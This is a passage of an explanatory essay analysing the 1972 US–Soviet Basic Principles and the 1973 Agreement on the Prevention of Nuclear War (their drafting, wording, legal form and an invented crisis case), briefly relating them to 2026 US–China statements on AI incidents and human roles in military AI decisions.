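# The 1972 Basic Principles and the 1973 Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement, and what they imply for US–China leaders' statements on AI

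## What were these two accords, and where did they come from?

The Basic Principles of Relations and the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War are two short Cold War accords between the United States and the Soviet Union. President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, signed the first in Moscow on 29 May 1972. Its twelve paragraphs, which The American Presidency Project's *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972) gives in full, commit both countries to restraint and to avoiding military confrontation. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the second in Washington on 22 June 1973, during Brezhnev's return visit. The most definite of its eight articles requires the two governments to consult urgently whenever a risk of nuclear war appears.

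The second accord grew out of the first. The preamble to the *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1973), in the United Nations Treaty Series, takes the Basic Principles as its starting point. In *News Conference by Henry Kissinger (25 June 1973)*, Kissinger (1973), who was Nixon's national security adviser and chief negotiator, described the new agreement as the old principles taken "one step further". Neither accord limits a weapon, creates a body to apply it, or gives either side a way to check on the other. Their legal standing is a little odd. Washington and Moscow circulated the 1972 text at the United Nations under cover of a letter, Malik and Bush (1972), *Letter dated 2 June 1972*, while the United States registered the 1973 text there as a treaty in February 1974. Yet in September 1974, in *Detente With the Soviet Union*, a statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee,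 Kissinger denied that either was a legal contract and called them "an aspiration and a yardstick by which we assess Soviet behavior".

### Détente, linkage and peaceful coexistence

Both accords came out of détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension that lasted from about 1969 to 1979. The Hoover Institution's *Things Not Foreseen at Paris* traces the word to French and British diplomats who tried to improve relations with Germany before the First World War. Kissinger, who is still associated with the policy, said in an interview at the National Security Archive that the term does not "really mean more than a certain relaxation of tension". He had given the Senate a more exact definition in 1974, describing détente as a search for a more constructive relationship, a process with no fixed end point. He said it had four parts: agreed principles, political talks, economic relations and arms control.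 The two accords made up the agreed principles.

Linkage was the Nixon administration's practice of tying progress on one issue to Soviet conduct on others. Nixon set it out two weeks into his presidency, in a letter of 4 February 1969 to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird that appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. Nixon wrote that Soviet leaders could not expect "to reap the benefits of cooperation in one area" while exploiting tension elsewhere. He therefore thought the timing of talks on strategic weapons should depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations over Vietnam. Two days later, Kissinger explained to reporters that if arms control was separated too far from politics, it might become a safety valve that made political conflict safer to pursue.

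It is harder to say how closely progress on arms was tied to progress on political questions. Within the month Nixon told congressional leaders that the second was not a "condition" of the first. Moscow seems to have been unsure too. The American diplomat Malcolm Toon, whose comments on Nixon's first meeting with the Soviet ambassador appear in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, thought the Soviets "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage". In any case, a policy that judges the other side's behavior worldwide needs a general standard. The accords later put one in writing, which is presumably what Kissinger meant by a yardstick.

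Peaceful coexistence was the Soviet doctrine that states with opposed social systems avoid war while the ideological struggle between them continues. Western readers can easily miss the second part. Georgii Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, explained the doctrine to readers of the party journal *Kommunist* in *On Soviet-American Relations* (Arbatov, 1973). He welcomed the Moscow accords warmly, mainly because Washington had accepted in writing a principle that many Americans used to dismiss as a communist trick. But he also wrote that dealings with America would, in the historical sense, "remain relations of struggle". He quoted Brezhnev as saying that the class struggle would continue in economics, politics and ideology, and that Soviet policy would try to steer it away from war and an uncontrolled arms race.

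In the first of the Basic Principles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that peaceful coexistence was the only possible basis for their relations in the nuclear age. An American could sign this believing that "restraint" covered rivalry in Africa and the Middle East, while a Soviet official could sign it expecting that rivalry to continue by means short of a superpower war. Much of the later quarrel over the accords stems from this difference in interpretation.

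### From the back channel to the two summits

Most of the bargaining went through Kissinger and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Nixon told Dobrynin at their first meeting, in February 1969, that he wanted a direct link between the White House and the Soviet leaders, and the Politburo agreed. Kissinger writes in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that this link, later called "the Channel", grew into almost daily exchanges and was the main venue for relations between the two countries from 1971. Nixon limited the State Department's role, in part because it disliked linkage and preferred to negotiate each issue on its own merits. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, and Brezhnev were at the Soviet end. Brezhnev emerged as the dominant figure only in the summer of 1971, and until then the Americans were not certain which of three men in Moscow was Nixon's counterpart.

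In September 1970 Washington faced Soviet crews in the air defenses along the Suez Canal, a Syrian invasion of Jordan and the construction of a Soviet submarine base in Cuba. Moscow then put off a summit, hoping to get its way over Berlin first. Dobrynin's memoirs attribute this reverse form of linkage to Gromyko. Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing in July 1971 changed Moscow's calculation, and by October the US and Soviet governments had announced a summit in Moscow. Three weeks before the summit, Nixon resumed the bombing of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and mined its harbors. Brezhnev received him anyway. This is Kissinger's account, and it presents linkage favorably, but the sequence of events is not in doubt.

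The Basic Principles came out of that summit. According to the reference work American Foreign Relations, the Soviet side drafted the text and the Americans accepted it without significant changes. The same work says the declaration "papered over" the rivalry's central conflicts and was bound to disappoint. Nixon may not have expected much of it either. Kissinger recalls that Nixon was suspicious of formal declarations and saw them as a tool that would help if they worked and could rally the public against Soviet violations if they did not.

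The second accord took another year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides exchanged general ideas about preventing nuclear war in the last session of the Moscow summit. Kissinger told reporters that this was already the third time the subject had come up. He went to see the Soviet leaders again in September 1972 and May 1973, and Gromyko came to the United States between those trips. Little was left to settle by the time Brezhnev arrived for his visit of 18–25 June 1973. Nixon and Brezhnev spent 47 hours together that week, by the White House's count, but Kissinger said that both sides had clearly understood the range of possible results since April or May.

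Détente went on for six more years, never very securely. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* describes it as forever close to collapse, with hawks, human rights advocates and the Soviet military all working against it, and ends the era with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The main dates, several of which also appear in the U.S. Department of State's *A Short History of the Department of State* and in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Détente Texts*, are these:

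| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 1969 | Nixon takes office |
| 17 February 1969 | Nixon meets Dobrynin for the first time and proposes a direct link |
| November 1969 | The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) begin |
| July 1971 | Kissinger visits Beijing in secret |
| September 1971 | Four-power agreement on access to Berlin; US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents |
| 25 May 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement |
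| 26 May 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I Interim Agreement |
| 29 May 1972 | Basic Principles of Relations |
| 22 June 1973 | Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War |
| October 1973 | Arab–Israeli war |
| August 1974 | Nixon resigns; Gerald Ford succeeds him |
| November 1974 | Ford and Brezhnev meet at Vladivostok |
| 1974–75 | Angola crisis |
| 3 January 1975 | The Jackson–Vanik amendment ties Soviet trade terms to freedom of emigration |
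| 1 August 1975 | Helsinki Accords |
| December 1979 | The Soviet Union invades Afghanistan |

### Three kinds of agreement

Within five days in May 1972, the Moscow summit produced three different kinds of commitment between the United States and the Soviet Union: an arms limit, an operational agreement and a declaratory accord.

The SALT I Interim Agreement froze land-based missile launchers at the existing 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It allowed the Americans up to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviets up to 950 on 62. The text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), also deals with cheating. Each side would watch the other by "national technical means", chiefly reconnaissance satellites, and neither would interfere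 with the other's satellites or conceal launchers from them. A standing joint commission would help to carry the agreement out. The negotiators agreed not to enlarge missile silos "significantly" and recorded that this allowed an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent, but they failed to agree on what a "heavy" missile was.

An operational agreement prescribes specific acts, such as giving notice, signaling or keeping a distance, and does not limit the size of forces. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other and made threatening passes. To stop this, Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972 (Naval Historical Foundation, *We are not hearing about any fiftieth anniversary IncSea celebrations*, 2022). According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, ships on surveillance must stay at a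 safe distance, crews must use accepted international signals when they maneuver close together, and neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships or shine lights on their bridges. Each navy generally gives three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides report incidents through their naval attachés and meet every year to review how the rules are working.

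A declaratory accord states principles or intentions and sets no measurable limit, procedure or check. The Basic Principles fit this definition fully. They call efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" inconsistent with peaceful relations, but nobody defined the phrase in writing. The 1973 agreement fits almost as well. Its duty to consult in a nuclear crisis is somewhat closer to an operational commitment because it names an act, but the article doesn't specify a channel, a deadline or who decides that a crisis has begun.

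Kissinger was unimpressed by the complaint that the 1973 agreement was nonbinding. "No agreement in history has ever enforced itself," he told the press that June; compliance always depends on the parties' willingness, or on what they stand to gain and lose. The SALT I Interim Agreement supports his point, since either side could leave on six months' notice if it judged its supreme interests at risk. But his argument leaves out how easily each side can tell whether the other is complying. A satellite can count silos, and a captain knows when a destroyer has cut across his bow, but two governments can argue indefinitely about whether a shipment of tanks to Egypt counts as seeking unilateral advantage, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

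American and Chinese leaders have now begun to make their own broad statements about artificial intelligence. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. In November they agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The channel could become an operational agreement if the two governments write rules for it. The second pledge is declaratory so far, and the phrase "relationship of strategic stability" in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) would fit in the 1972 text. Nobody can know yet whether the two governments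 will abide by such statements in a crisis. The Soviet–American accords do have a record, which begins with the war that broke out in the Middle East less than four months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the second one.

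## What did the two texts commit each side to do?

Whether that war broke the accords depends on what they required, which is harder to establish than their short length suggests. Most of the later arguments depend on a handful of phrases.

### The Basic Principles

The American Presidency Project's text of the twelve principles does not contain "shall", the word treaty lawyers use to impose a duty. The usual verb is "will", though several passages use weaker ones, such as "recognize", "intend" or "reaffirm".

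The first principle, on peaceful coexistence, is a shared premise, and it is hard to think of anything short of war that would breach it. The two countries add that differences in ideology are no obstacle to normal relations based on sovereignty, equality, non-interference and mutual advantage. In Soviet doctrine, "peaceful coexistence" included the ideological struggle, but Kissinger used the phrase more casually. At a news conference on 25 June 1973, he referred to "the fact of peaceful coexistence", as though it simply meant that two nuclear powers were not fighting each other (CVCE, 2003).

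The second principle, which deals most directly with conduct, commits both countries to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and prevent nuclear war, to settle differences by peaceful means, and to "always exercise restraint in their mutual relations". If Moscow ships tanks to a third country, a Soviet lawyer can argue that the promise of restraint doesn't apply, because the shipment belongs to Moscow's relations with that country and not to its "mutual relations" with Washington. An American lawyer would point to the next paragraph, in which both sides recognize that seeking "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" is inconsistent with their objectives. Dealings with third countries are the obvious example of seeking advantage "indirectly".

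The American has the better of that exchange, but the two governments only "recognize" that seeking unilateral advantage is inconsistent with good relations. They don't promise not to seek it. The paragraph also makes peaceful relations depend on each side's recognition of the other's security interests "based on the principle of equality", which makes it harder to tell what counts as seeking unilateral advantage. Suppose that one superpower has bases and friends all over a region and the other has very few. If the weaker one tries to catch up, it could be seeking an advantage at its rival's expense, or only the equality that the same paragraph endorses. If the stronger one works to keep its rival out, it is unclear which of them is seeking unilateral advantage. Settling these questions would require an agreed starting point, and the two governments never wrote one down.

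Under the third principle, both countries have a "special responsibility", along with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, to do everything in their power to prevent conflicts that would raise international tensions. This is the strongest ground for demanding that a superpower hold back a client that is about to start a war. But this responsibility is hard to reconcile with the eleventh principle, in which the two countries claim no special rights in world affairs and recognize the sovereign equality of all states.

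In the fifth principle, the two sides reaffirm their readiness to keep exchanging views on problems of mutual interest, "when necessary" at the highest level, but neither commits to sharing any particular information. The twelfth principle does not affect any obligations that either country had "earlier assumed" toward others, so US commitments to NATO and Soviet commitments to the Warsaw Pact came first.

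The remaining principles cover respect for existing agreements, arms limitation and disarmament, trade, science, culture, and joint commissions where feasible. The communiqué from the same summit, which Malik and Bush sent to the Security Council with the principles, provides for a joint commercial commission, to meet in Moscow that summer, and another for science and technology, but there was no commission on restraint.

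### The 1973 agreement, article by article

Article I of the 1973 agreement describes removing the danger of nuclear war, and of any use of nuclear weapons, as "an objective" of both countries' policies. An earlier Soviet draft would have committed them to removing the danger outright. That draft appears in CIA's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), together with a later draft and American notes on it that Kissinger handed to Chinese diplomats five weeks before the signing. According to the notes, the obligation had been changed to an objective. The second half of Article I is firmer, stating that the parties "will act in such a manner as to" prevent dangerous situations, avoid military confrontations and exclude nuclear war, both between themselves and with other countries.

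Article II commits each party to "proceed from the premise" that it will refrain from the threat or use of force against the other, the other's allies and other countries, "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security". A reporter at the White House briefing that day asked whether this qualifier left a large loophole. The Soviet Union had presumably seen no danger to international peace in its invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the United States none in its operations against North Vietnam. Kissinger (1973), in *News Conference by Henry Kissinger*, replied that a signatory looking for an excuse to go to war would find one. He added that other countries' reactions would help determine what endangered peace. On this view, a country using force cannot decide alone whether it has breached Article II.

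Kissinger was already making exceptions to Article II. American aircraft were bombing Cambodia at the time, and he said the article did not cover that campaign because it had been in progress during the negotiations and nobody had raised it. The text of Article II has no exception for wars in progress. He ended the same answer by saying that the agreement would have no significance if the parties treated it like "a sharp lawyer pushing against the limits of every clause". The agreement therefore depended on goodwill, which is less dependable between rivals than between friends.

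Under Article III, each party's dealings with the other, and with third countries, must fit the agreement's purposes. Kissinger interpreted the agreement as bilateral but its obligations as multilateral, though other countries gained no way to invoke them.

Article IV is the consultation clause. It applies in any of these situations:

- relations between the United States and the Soviet Union appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict;
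- relations between one of them and some other country appear to involve that risk;
- relations between two other countries appear to involve the risk of nuclear war between the superpowers, or between one superpower and another country.

The clause does not cover a nuclear war confined to third countries. The Soviet draft would have covered one, but according to the American notes, the narrower wording was a way to avoid creating a general right to interfere in other countries' quarrels. The clause also does not cover a conventional war between third countries, unless it looks likely to draw a superpower into a nuclear conflict.

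When the clause applies, the two governments "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations" and do all they can to avert the danger. They don't have to reach agreement, stop what they are doing or hold their forces still while they talk. The article also doesn't specify to whom the risk must "appear". If Moscow sees a danger of nuclear war and Washington sees a bluff, one can argue either that Moscow's alarm obliges both to consult or that neither has to consult until both are alarmed.

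Kissinger gave differing accounts of what would trigger the duty to consult. In May, according to the CIA record, he told the Chinese that the agreement would oblige the Soviet Union to consult Washington before "taking any military acts". Later in the same conversation, he limited this to cases where the superpowers might fight each other or threaten a third country with war. In June, he told reporters that the duty arose if either country "contemplates nuclear war" with anyone. The first version is much broader than Article IV, since most military acts carry no visible nuclear risk. The June version is too narrow, because two governments can come close to nuclear war without either contemplating it.

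Article V allows each party to inform the Security Council, the UN Secretary-General and allied or other governments about the progress and outcome of these consultations. Neither party is required to do so, which means allies have no right to be informed.

Article VI lists what the agreement does not affect:

- the right of individual or collective self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter;
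- the other provisions of the Charter, including those on maintaining and restoring peace;
- obligations that either party has undertaken toward allies or other countries in "treaties, agreements, and other appropriate documents".

The last item is very broad. The Soviet draft had mentioned only treaties and agreements. According to the American notes in the CIA record, Washington would count presidential letters among the additional documents. A presidential letter is easy to write, and Article VI has no equivalent of the words "earlier assumed" in the twelfth Basic Principle. One could therefore argue that a superpower may create a new exemption by making a new promise to a client. That reading is probably wrong, since the agreement would then restrain nobody, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

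Article VI is also why the agreement did not ban the first use of nuclear weapons. NATO's defense of Western Europe relied on the option of answering a conventional Soviet attack with nuclear weapons. Kissinger assured reporters that the article fully covered NATO obligations and that, if war came anyway, the agreement placed "no particular restraint" on how the parties fought it.

The 1973 agreement entered into force on signature under Article VIII. Article VII gives it unlimited duration, with no procedure for withdrawing, and Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists it as still in force. It has outlasted the arms limits of its period and their successors. TASS's *Strategic arms agreements between the Soviet Union/Russia and the US* (2026) gives 5 February 2026 as the expiry date of the last treaty regulating the two countries' strategic arsenals.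 Perhaps neither government has found the 1973 agreement burdensome enough to be worth leaving.

### The pledges side by side

The table lists the main pledges. "Addressee" means the party toward whom a government must act, and a dash means the text specifies nothing.

| Pledge | Verb | Trigger | Addressee | Deadline | Who judges a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, first: peaceful coexistence | "will proceed from" | – | Each other | – | – |
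| 1972, second: avoid confrontations and nuclear war | "will do their utmost" | – | – | – | – |
| 1972, second: restraint | "will always exercise" | – | Each other | – | – |
| 1972, second: unilateral advantage | "recognize" as inconsistent | – | Each other | – | – |
| 1972, third: keep conflicts from arising | "have a special responsibility" | – | – | – | – |
| 1972, fifth: exchange views | "reaffirm their readiness" | "When necessary", for leaders' meetings | Each other | – | – |
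| 1972, eleventh: no special rights | "make no claim" | – | – | – | – |
| 1973, Article I: prevent dangerous situations | "will act in such a manner as to" | – | – | – | – |
| 1973, Article II: no threat or use of force | "proceed from the premise" | Danger to international peace and security | The other party, its allies, other countries | – | – |
| 1973, Article IV: consult | "shall immediately enter into" | Apparent risk of nuclear war | Each other | "Immediately" | – |
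| 1973, Article V: inform others | "shall be free to" | Consultations under Article IV | UN, allied and other governments | – | – |

The last column is empty in every row, so each government judged its own conduct and the other's. Either could accuse the other of bad faith at any time, and the accused could deny it without contradicting the text. Where a trigger is missing, nobody can say when the duty to prevent conflict begins, so nobody can show that a government acted too late, and a government that has done nothing can say that the time for action had not arrived.

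Article IV is the strongest article in either document. It is the only one where "shall" imposes a positive duty, and it has a trigger and a loose deadline. But its trigger is less clear-cut than those in the US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents of September 1971. As Russia Matters summarizes that agreement, each side must notify the other immediately if a nuclear risk arises because its warning systems detect unidentified objects, and must give advance notice of planned missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction. An officer on duty can recognize these events. Article IV applies when relations between two countries "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict", which is a political judgment that a government may have good reasons to avoid making openly.

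### Legal form, and why the Senate had no vote

In international law, "treaty" covers almost any written agreement that states intend to be legally binding. In American constitutional law, it covers only agreements that the president makes with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents also make executive agreements, which can bind the United States internationally without that vote.

Under the usual test, set out in a State Department memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, a document is binding if the parties intended it to be, whatever its title. That intent is inferred from the document's language, the circumstances and the parties' own explanations.

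By this test the Basic Principles are a political commitment. They have no clause on entry into force, duration or which language versions are authentic, although the opening formula, "Have agreed as follows", and occasional references to "the Parties" sound like a treaty. In the communiqué that Malik and Bush circulated, the two sides "adopted" a "document" and expressed a "firm intention" to act in accordance with it. A year later Kissinger recalled the description of the principles as "a roadmap on a road that no one was forced to travel". The document took effect as a statement of policy when Nixon and Brezhnev signed it, and it did not need Senate approval.

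The 1973 agreement is harder to classify. In form it is an executive agreement. Unlike the Basic Principles, it has final clauses, including one that makes the English and Russian texts equally authentic. The United States registered it with the United Nations, and the State Department published it as number 7654 in its series of treaties and other international acts, according to the Monthly Catalog's *Prevention of nuclear war*.

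Reporters asked why the 1973 agreement was not being submitted to the Senate as a treaty. Kissinger answered that it was a general statement of policy and required no particular positive action from the United States. When a reporter pointed out that the limited nuclear test ban of 1963 had gone to the Senate, Kissinger said the test ban had significantly changed American arms policy, whereas this agreement was more like a formal declaration of principles than a set of specific obligations that anyone could apply automatically. Yet minutes earlier he had called it "a formal obligation", and in May he had told the Chinese that it would create a legal obligation. His claim that it required no positive action is also hard to reconcile with Article IV, which requires the two sides to consult.

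On the day of the signing, the White House was still discussing the agreement's legal form and Congress's role. Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape 946, Conversation 5*, a log of topics from that morning, shows that Nixon and Kissinger discussed the State Department's review, legal language and a possible congressional resolution. Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* lists "Treaty compared to agreement" and a suggestion by Secretary of State William Rogers among the topics of their telephone call after the ceremony. Between the two conversations, Kissinger told reporters that Nixon would talk to congressional leaders about how Congress could register its support "if it wishes to do so". The agreement was in force without that support.

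Some senators wanted to stop the president from choosing whether an agreement would be handled as a treaty. A bill discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing in the 94th Congress (1975–76) would have let the Senate designate an agreement as a treaty, then hold up funds for carrying it out until the president submitted it. The bill would have given the Senate little leverage over the 1973 agreement, because talking to Moscow in a crisis requires no appropriation.

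The legal form made little difference to how either side could respond to a breach. A party to a binding agreement has a right to enforce it under international law, while a breach of a political commitment invites "an appropriate political response", in the words of the State Department memorandum. But neither accord named a court or other body to hear complaints. If Moscow had refused to consult in 1974, Washington could have protested, canceled a summit or held up a trade deal, and it could have done the same over a breach of the Basic Principles. The most defensible view is that the 1973 agreement was legally binding, and that the duty to consult was nearly the only part definite enough to break.

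### An invented case

Imagine two countries, Arvania and Belmora, neither of which has nuclear weapons. Arvania gets its arms from the Soviet Union and has had a friendship treaty with it since 1970. Belmora relies on the United States. It has no defense treaty with the Americans, but a US president promised it support in a 1969 letter. Belmora holds a province it took from Arvania in an earlier war. In the summer of 1974, Arvania's generals plan a surprise attack to take it back, and Soviet advisers learn of the plan ten days before the attack is due.

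The third Basic Principle clearly applies, because this conflict will raise international tensions. The duty under Article I to prevent dangerous situations clearly applies too. An honest reader in Washington would conclude that Moscow must restrain Arvania, or at least warn the United States. If Moscow kept quiet, it would give a Soviet client the benefit of surprise, which looks very much like an indirect unilateral advantage.

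An equally honest reader in Moscow could agree that the Soviet Union should counsel against war but deny that it had to reveal an ally's plans. The fifth principle calls for exchanges of views, and a general remark that the region is close to war might satisfy it. Article IV would apply only if the attack appeared to carry a nuclear risk, and a limited war over one province might not appear to carry one ten days before it began. If Belmora were planning the attack instead, each reader would probably make the argument the other makes here.

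If Arvania attacks and both superpowers fly in weapons, Article II applies to any force the superpowers themselves use, but it is unclear whether it also covers supplying weapons for someone else's war. At the June briefing, a reporter asked Kissinger whether it covered arms for the two sides in Indochina, and he answered only about the bombing of Cambodia. Each superpower could claim that its own airlift was a response to the other's, and that the other was seeking unilateral advantage.

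Both sides would then turn to Article VI. The United States would say that Belmora is the victim of an armed attack and that American help is collective self-defense. Moscow would reply that Arvania is recovering its own territory, and would also cite the friendship treaty. Washington would cite the 1969 letter, but the wording is again a problem, because the article protects "obligations" in appropriate documents and a letter may contain only an assurance. Kissinger drew this distinction in 1975 when, according to *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, he told senators that many provisions in American documents with Israel were statements of policy and not binding commitments.

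After two weeks, Belmora's army has crossed into Arvania and is approaching the capital. Moscow readies airborne divisions, and Washington raises the alert level of its nuclear forces. Article IV now applies on almost any reading, so both governments must consult immediately. Suppose Moscow has already sent a message proposing that the superpowers send troops together and adding that it may have to act alone if Washington refuses. A Soviet reader can call this consultation, since the message was urgent, went to the right addressee and proposed a way to end the fighting. An American reader can call it a threat of force, which Article II forbids. The American alert can likewise be read as a precaution that leaves the United States free to talk, or as a nuclear threat made before talks had properly begun.

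## Why did Moscow want the accords, and why did Washington sign?

Much of the vagueness in the 1973 agreement was deliberate. Moscow had asked for a short, clear promise that neither superpower would use nuclear weapons against the other, and American and British officials spent about a year making it longer and weaker. The Basic Principles took far less time, and accounts differ on who shaped them.

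### The secret trip of April 1972

Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow a month before the summit to prepare for it and to discuss the Vietnam War. *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIV, Soviet Union* (Geyer, Howland and Sieg, 2006) dates the trip from 19 April. North Vietnam had begun an all-out offensive on 30 March, and American bombers had since hit four Soviet merchant ships by accident, according to the Nixon Foundation. Nixon sent Kissinger an eight-page memorandum, which the Foundation says the president dictated personally. The Soviet side had a draft declaration of principles ready, and Kissinger and Gromyko settled most of the text before Kissinger went home.

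The State Department had no part in this. In a cable from Moscow, *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1972), Kissinger called his results "a major accomplishment" that Nixon could claim the following week, just when he might have to "go very hard on Vietnam". He added that Rogers, the secretary of state, had as much to do with it as with the Berlin settlement. This was presumably a joke at Rogers's expense, since Kissinger credits the back channel with that settlement too. A year later he told British visitors that almost everything in the administration ran on two tracks, one for the bureaucrats and one for private conversations like theirs, according to the White House record of that meeting.

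The State Department employed most of the government's treaty lawyers, and one of them might well have asked what "unilateral advantage" meant. But Moscow might equally well have refused to define it, so it is hard to say how much harm the secrecy did.

Accounts also differ on how much of the Soviet draft the Americans changed. American Foreign Relations says they changed nothing significant, but Kissinger remembered reworking the draft with his aides during the April talks. The signed text is consistent with both accounts. Peaceful coexistence and the principle of equality are plainly Soviet contributions. The promise of restraint and the language about unilateral advantage sound more like Nixon's 1969 letter on linkage, but a Soviet drafter who had followed American policy for three years could also have written them. Whatever the Americans changed, the phrases Moscow cared about survived,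 and nobody made those Washington cared about more precise.

### The Soviet proposal on nuclear weapons

Brezhnev used the same April meetings to raise a separate agreement on nuclear weapons, and in May 1972 the Soviets produced a draft. Under it, each superpower would have accepted an "obligation not to use nuclear weapons against each other". This wording comes from webofevil's *Soviets befuddled by British civil service*, a blog copy of what appears to be a 2006 newspaper story about declassified British files. It is consistent with the official records.

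The promise worried the Americans for two reasons. One was that NATO relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack. If the United States gave up that threat, Soviet leaders could start a conventional war in Europe, where their conventional forces were much stronger, without expecting a nuclear reply. Even if they never did, West German politicians would have to allow for the possibility and might begin to accommodate Moscow.

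The other reason was China, which the promise did not cover. A Soviet leader considering a nuclear strike on China would know in advance that the United States had promised not to respond with nuclear weapons. A second Soviet draft that summer added language to protect each superpower's allies, but it would still have left Moscow freer to attack China, which was not an American ally.

Washington could have refused the accords, as it had refused a Soviet proposal in 1970. At the SALT talks that year, Soviet negotiators suggested joint action against any third nuclear power that planned a "provocative" attack, and joint retaliation if the attack had already happened. The target was clearly China. Washington said no at once and quickly told its NATO allies, in case they heard of the idea from someone else. *The Real Question…Europe's Security* (Kleiman 1973), an essay by a New York Times journalist,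 takes this account from John Newhouse's history of the talks.

On 10 August 1972, Kissinger told Thomas Brimelow, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, why he would not refuse this time. According to Brimelow's record, which the National Security Archive has published, the reasons were partly domestic. The administration did not want to look like either hawks or doves, and it could act firmly only if people saw it working for détente, so Nixon did not want to rebuff Brezhnev. Kissinger also thought that the Russians opened negotiations with an extreme position and retreated to their real instructions if the other side stayed calm. If it stayed calm again, talks might begin in which "their teeth could be drawn".

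These are reasons to keep talking, but not to want an agreement. Most of the arguments that the agreement would be useful in itself appear in records from the following spring, when the negotiators were close to completing it.

### Operation Hullabaloo

No American official outside the White House knew of the Soviet drafts, so Kissinger could not ask the State Department for help. He also disliked both of the replies his own staff had written. He turned instead to the British, who gave the matter the code name Hullabaloo. Brimelow and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, of Kissinger's staff, began a third version shortly after noon on 10 August and discussed it with Kissinger at half past four.

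Kissinger let Brimelow take copies of the Soviet drafts on condition that they stay in the office of Burke Trend, the British cabinet secretary, and that nobody distribute them. The next day Trend sent the records of the meeting to the foreign and defense secretaries, and noted in his covering minute that this formally breached Kissinger's condition.

Brimelow thought that any text Moscow might accept was likely to weaken confidence in the American deterrent and create new doubts in NATO, and that it was best to let the proposal drop. But he also thought that Nixon and Kissinger would go ahead whatever he said, so Britain should concentrate on making their reply as harmless as possible.

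Britain had another reason to help Kissinger. On the same day, Patrick Nairne, a defense official who had come with Brimelow, asked for American help in keeping Britain's nuclear missiles effective. He left with a note of four options, three of which involved the American Poseidon missile or its successor. Neither record links the two subjects, but refusing Kissinger a favor would have been awkward while Britain was seeking this help.

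Gromyko read a later American draft at lunch with Kissinger on 2 October 1972. According to the American memorandum of the conversation, the draft said the two countries would "intend to work toward the establishment of binding obligations" that would effectively preclude the use of nuclear weapons. Gromyko objected that this was still only a goal. Kissinger offered to change "intend" to "will", but Gromyko still called the draft weaker than the Basic Principles and said that being afraid to accept an obligation was "tantamount to justifying the use of nuclear weapons".

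Dobrynin asked whether the Americans intended to use nuclear weapons. "Obviously not," Kissinger said, and explained that America's allies depended more heavily on them for their defense. Dobrynin replied that the Soviet draft already had an article about existing alliances.

Dobrynin had a point. If alliance obligations overrode the promise, the United States could still use nuclear weapons to defend West Germany, and the promise would forbid little that Washington wanted to do. The problem was how the document would look. Newspapers would print the renunciation from its first article, and West German readers would have to trust that a later article cancelled most of it.

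By the end, Kissinger seemed to concede the principle. He said the American side had looked at the problem in the wrong way, and should see whether it could essentially accept the Soviet first article and put its own qualifications elsewhere. Gromyko answered that the document already had plenty of qualifications. But Kissinger had told Brimelow in August that the United States would not contemplate an unqualified renunciation, and he never agreed to one, so he was probably still trying to whittle down the Soviet proposal.

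He promised Gromyko a definite answer in early November, but the talks ran on into the spring. The Nixon Presidential Library lists the avoidance of an obligation, a commission and delay among the topics of a taped conversation at Camp David on 2 February 1973, probably between Kissinger and Trend. On 5 March, Kissinger went through the draft with Nixon. The Nixon Foundation's log of that conversation (1973) lists Brimelow, Soviet acceptance and China's response among the topics. Kissinger told British officials that month that he liked Brimelow's version because it was long, comprehensive and vague, and "gave the impression of conveying more but in fact meant a great deal less", in the words of the minute that webofevil reproduces.

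The draft that Kissinger discussed with Trend and Brimelow on 19 April 1973 included an article, suggested by the British, on a joint US–Soviet group to study and consult. It would have changed the agreement a good deal, but Moscow wanted it removed. Kissinger had serious doubts too. He thought an "unsubtle reader" would take it as a sign of condominium, the joint rule of two great powers over everyone else, and asked, "What else would a condominium do?" He also worried that Moscow could use the group to force talks on subjects Washington preferred to put off.

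Brimelow did not defend the article. According to the White House record, the British had expected Moscow to reject it and had proposed it to test whether Soviet leaders were serious. It was "not something in which we really believed". The article, which was the closest any of these drafts came to a standing body, was dropped.

### What Washington took out

The table follows the central pledge through the drafts.

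| Date | Draft | Central pledge |
|---|---|---|
| May 1972 | Soviet | An obligation not to use nuclear weapons against each other |
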